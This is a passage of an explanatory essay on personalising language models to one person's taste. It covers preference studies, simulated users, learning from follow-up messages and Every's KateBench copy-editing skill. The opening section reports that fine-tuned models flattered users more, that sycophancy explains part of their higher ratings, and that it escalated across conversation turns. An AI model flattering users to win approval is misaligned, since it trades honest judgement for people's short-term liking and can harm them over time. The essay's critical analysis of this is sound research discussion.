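Participants preferred longer replies, and an extra 100 characters multiplied their odds of choosing a first reply by 1.57. The tuned models' first replies averaged 71 characters longer than the other two models'. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the personalised model still led the untuned one significantly, while the pooled model's lead shrank more.

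The tuned models also flattered people more. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. The table combines two of their results: how much fine-tuning raised each trait, and how much higher participants rated a conversation for each extra point of that trait, with length held equal. The last column multiplies the two.

| Trait | Increase from fine-tuning | Rating points per extra point | Product |
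|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, tailored content | 0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Behaving like a friend | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

By this rough calculation, flattery and friendliness account for a little under half of the improvement associated with the three traits. These are correlations, so they don't show that flattery caused anyone to prefer a model, but they are a reason to doubt that the whole improvement is better judgement.

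A person may enjoy flattery very consistently, but so do most people, so this preference does little to distinguish one person's taste from another's, and few would want an assistant to reproduce it. The editor could help to separate her liking for flattery from the rest of her taste by rating notes on a colleague's cuts as well as notes on her own. Praise for the colleague doesn't flatter her, so if she still prefers a note, it probably has some other merit.

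Sycophancy may also grow during use. In the human conversations, more sycophancy from either side, model or person, predicted more from the other in the next turn. Kirk and colleagues warn that traits people reward in a short test could harm those people over months, although the experiment did not follow anyone for that long.

### Tastes that differ from the average

In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) use simulated users to compare how well a model pleases the person it learned from and how well it pleases a stranger. A model that had learned only what everyone likes would please both equally. They used 115,396 votes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbot replies, to estimate how much users care about accuracy, length, tables, links and other features, and how much these tastes vary. They then drew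 the simulated users from the estimated range of tastes.

Researchers turned the strongest tastes of each of 100 invented users into at most four plain instructions, such as to be concise or to use tables. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 100 prompts, once without instructions and once with each user's instructions. Based on the estimated tastes, the intended user would prefer the answer written with instructions in 68% of comparisons, and the average user would prefer it in 49%.

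Flattery would have raised both figures, so this pattern is consistent with personal differences in taste. But nobody voted on the steered answers. Fradkin and colleagues used the same estimated tastes to write the instructions and to score the answers, so the result mainly shows that Gemini can follow such instructions and that the estimated tastes differ enough for this to matter. Links, emoji, tables and length accounted for nearly all the gain, and links alone accounted for 42% of it. The scoring counts links even if they don't work. If links had no value to anyone, the 68% would fall to 61%.

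It is also uncertain whether these tastes are lasting preferences of particular people. Fradkin and colleagues treated the votes as independent, so they can't distinguish someone who always dislikes tables from someone who didn't want one on that occasion. Asking the same users again later, as the studies of faces and paintings did, would help to tell the two apart.

They also show how to fit a reward model to one user from a few comparisons. The method starts with the average user's weight on each feature and learns how far this user's weight departs from it. In simplified form, it chooses the departures $v$ that maximise

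$$\sum_t \ln P(\text{choice}_t\mid v)-\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{2\sigma_k^2}$$

The first term rewards explaining the user's choices. The second penalises large departures, but penalises them less for features on which people vary a lot (where $\sigma_k$ is large).

For tables, the average weight is 0.16 and $\sigma$ is 0.78. Before any feedback, the method predicts that a new user will prefer a reply with a table to an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time. The prediction falls to 47% if the user picks the reply without a table once, and to about 31% after five such choices. For headings, the estimated variation between users is almost zero, so similar choices about headings would barely change the prediction.

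In simulations, Fradkin and colleagues used a method of this kind to choose among replies from ten models. Ten comparisons closed 29% of the gap between choosing the average user's favourite and choosing with perfect knowledge of the user's tastes, and 40 closed 58%. These gains are much larger than the negligible one from 15 comparisons with real quantum researchers, but the simulated task was easier, because the invented users had exactly the kind of tastes the method assumes and a table is much easier to detect than a deep idea. To use this method for the editor, the publisher would also need records from other editors to estimate how much editors' tastes vary.

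### Learning from what a person says next

People often react to a model's reply without rating it, for example by asking for a shorter one or pointing out that the model ignored an instruction. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use these follow-up messages as training data in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*.

Suppose a model begins an email with "Hey", to which it had given a probability of 0.40, and the user then asks for a more formal tone. The method shows the model this request and has it recalculate the probability of every token in its original email. If "Hey" now has a probability of 0.02, the training signal for that token is

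$$\ln\frac{0.02}{0.40}\approx -3.0$$

and training makes "Hey" less likely in similar emails. Tokens that became more probable get a positive signal. If the user simply changes the subject, the probabilities hardly move and the model learns almost nothing. As in DAgger, the model learns from its own attempts, but the user only has to react and doesn't have to supply the right answer.

Training on follow-ups from about 14,000 real conversations improved the general performance of several small models, usually modestly. To test personalisation, Kleine Buening and colleagues used simulated users, one of whom liked concise, casual replies suitable for beginners. After 50 interactions, this user preferred the adapted model's replies to the original model's more than 85% of the time, and after 200, more than 95%. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences, the model soon adapted.

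This is fast, but three adjectives describe the user's whole taste, and stating them in a prompt produced similar results. The same language model also played the user and judged the replies. Kirk and colleagues tested this kind of substitute by having GPT-4o play each of their participants. Even after reading a participant's real conversations, it picked the same favourite out of four as the participant only 40% of the time. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. GPT-4o recovered the overall order of the models fairly well, so simulated users may be adequate for comparing methods even if they misrepresent individuals. A newer model might do better at both.

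The method also depends on the model interpreting the feedback correctly. If the editor writes "Lose this, we get it" beside an anecdote, a good model may infer that the anecdote repeats a point readers already understand, while a weaker one may learn only to avoid anecdotes.

### A copy editor trained on one person's edits

The closest real counterpart to the magazine editor is Kate Lee, editor in chief of Every, a company that publishes writing about AI and sells AI tools, including one for writing. Every's chief executive, Dan Shipper, has spent years trying to automate part of her work. Every's *Can AI Learn Good Judgment?* (June 2026) describes an attempt to reproduce her copy-editing, the sentence-level corrections that take time she could spend on arguments and writers.

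Shipper first tried prompts, style guides and written instructions. These conveyed the rules that Lee could explain, but not how she chose between them when they conflicted. For example, she might cut one repetition as lazy but keep another for its rhythm. Shipper then fine-tuned three or four models on 30,027 of Lee's past suggestions. He tested each model by giving it the original versions of sentences she had edited and comparing its suggestions with hers. Each new version had to fix what the previous one had missed or made worse.

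His target was for a model to catch nine in ten of the edits Lee would make, offer suggestions that Lee could accept as written nine times in ten, and never introduce a serious error. In June, Every reported the target but no results.

According to Every's *The Case for Cloning Your Coworkers* (August 2026), earlier models weren't good enough to approach Lee's abilities, but Every considered this solved once OpenAI released GPT-5.6. Writers now run their articles through KateBench, which Every describes as a skill (a set of instructions that an AI agent loads for a particular job) based on Lee's past edits. Her edits therefore now appear to reach the model through its prompt rather than its weights. Lee still reviews each article afterwards, accepting, modifying or rejecting KateBench's suggestions and adding her own edits. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then uses her decisions to rewrite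 the skill.

This design is sensible because it collects two kinds of evidence missing from finished articles. Each old edit contains both the wording Lee rejected and the wording she preferred. Her reviews of KateBench add her verdicts on suggestions that no human writer or editor made, much as DAgger collects an expert's answers for positions that only the learner got into.

The case is much weaker evidence that a model has learned Lee's judgement. It concerns one editor, and the people reporting success work for a company that sells AI products. Platformer also reports that Every built the agent from about 30,000 edits and tested it against Lee's past work, but this comes from an interview with Shipper, so it doesn't independently confirm how well the agent performs.

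The test on hidden edits also leaves out the sentences that Lee chose not to change. If she would edit 20 sentences in a 200-sentence article, a model that catches 18 of them meets the first part of Shipper's target. But if it also changes one in twenty of the other 180, or nine sentences, she would accept at most 18 of its 27 suggestions, or 67%. Only her review of whole articles would reveal these unwanted changes.

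A population baseline would help even more. Most good copy editors would fix the same broken link or misplaced modifier, so a model could catch many of Lee's edits without learning anything specific to her. Every could build a second skill from another editor's corrections and run both on the same new articles. The difference in how many of Lee's edits each skill caught would measure the gain from using her corrections in particular. Without that comparison, the improvement with GPT-5.6 could mean that the model understands Lee better or just that it is better at copy-editing.

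Her reviews could gradually make the comparison harder, because the skill learns from what she accepts as well as what she would have done herself. Every could check for this by having her edit an occasional article before it goes through KateBench.

### Whether taste requires exploration

Some people doubt that copying or correction can ever be enough to teach taste, which they define as the ability to judge which long, uncertain projects will succeed. They think people must direct their own exploration to acquire it, by choosing a project, carrying it out and living with the result. On this view, a child learns more about choosing questions by designing a science experiment than by following someone else's plan.

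Pretraining gives a model no such control, because the model predicts text that other people wrote and its predictions don't affect what it reads next. Reinforcement learning lets the model act and see the consequences, but according to this argument it comes too late, after pretraining has committed most of the network to predicting other people. Later training can then sharpen existing abilities but can't easily produce a new outlook, especially one that rejects what a whole field takes for granted.

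An old experiment on kittens by Richard Held and Alan Hein gives the idea some support. One kitten walked around a chamber, pulling another in a small carriage, so both saw much the same things. The active kitten learned to guide its movements by sight. The passive one didn't put out its paws when the researchers lowered it towards a surface, and didn't avoid a visible drop.

The racing results fit this quite well, since the model learned to recover from mistakes only by training on laps it had partly steered itself. But a human still supplied the correct action every time, so the model needed experience of its own mistakes but didn't need to choose its own aims. Foster and colleagues' theorem goes further in the other direction, because it shows that a copy can match an expert without any exploration if it can represent the expert's strategy and has enough demonstrations.

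Predicting someone's taste is also a different task from acquiring it. Lee may have needed years of making choices and regretting some of them to become the editor she is. A model of her only has to predict the decisions she makes as a result, and it can learn from her experience without repeating it. The exploration argument is therefore stronger as a claim about exceptional work than as a claim about how individuals differ.

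The strong version now looks doubtful even for exceptional work. Like other language models, Claude Opus 5.5 was first trained to predict other people's text, yet it outperformed the best expert attempt on TasteVal's research problems. Those problems were fixed and scored, so the result doesn't show that a model can found a new field. The result is also consistent with a weaker version, that a model needs some practice at acting, because reinforcement learning gives models such practice.

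None of the personalisation trials isolates the effect of letting a model control its own exploration, but a version of the kitten experiment could. Two copies of a model would learn from the same editor. One would choose which articles to work on and what to try, and the editor would correct its attempts. The other would train on the same attempts and corrections without having chosen any of them. If the first copy then predicted the editor's decisions on new articles better, that would show that control over exploration matters even for copying someone else's taste.
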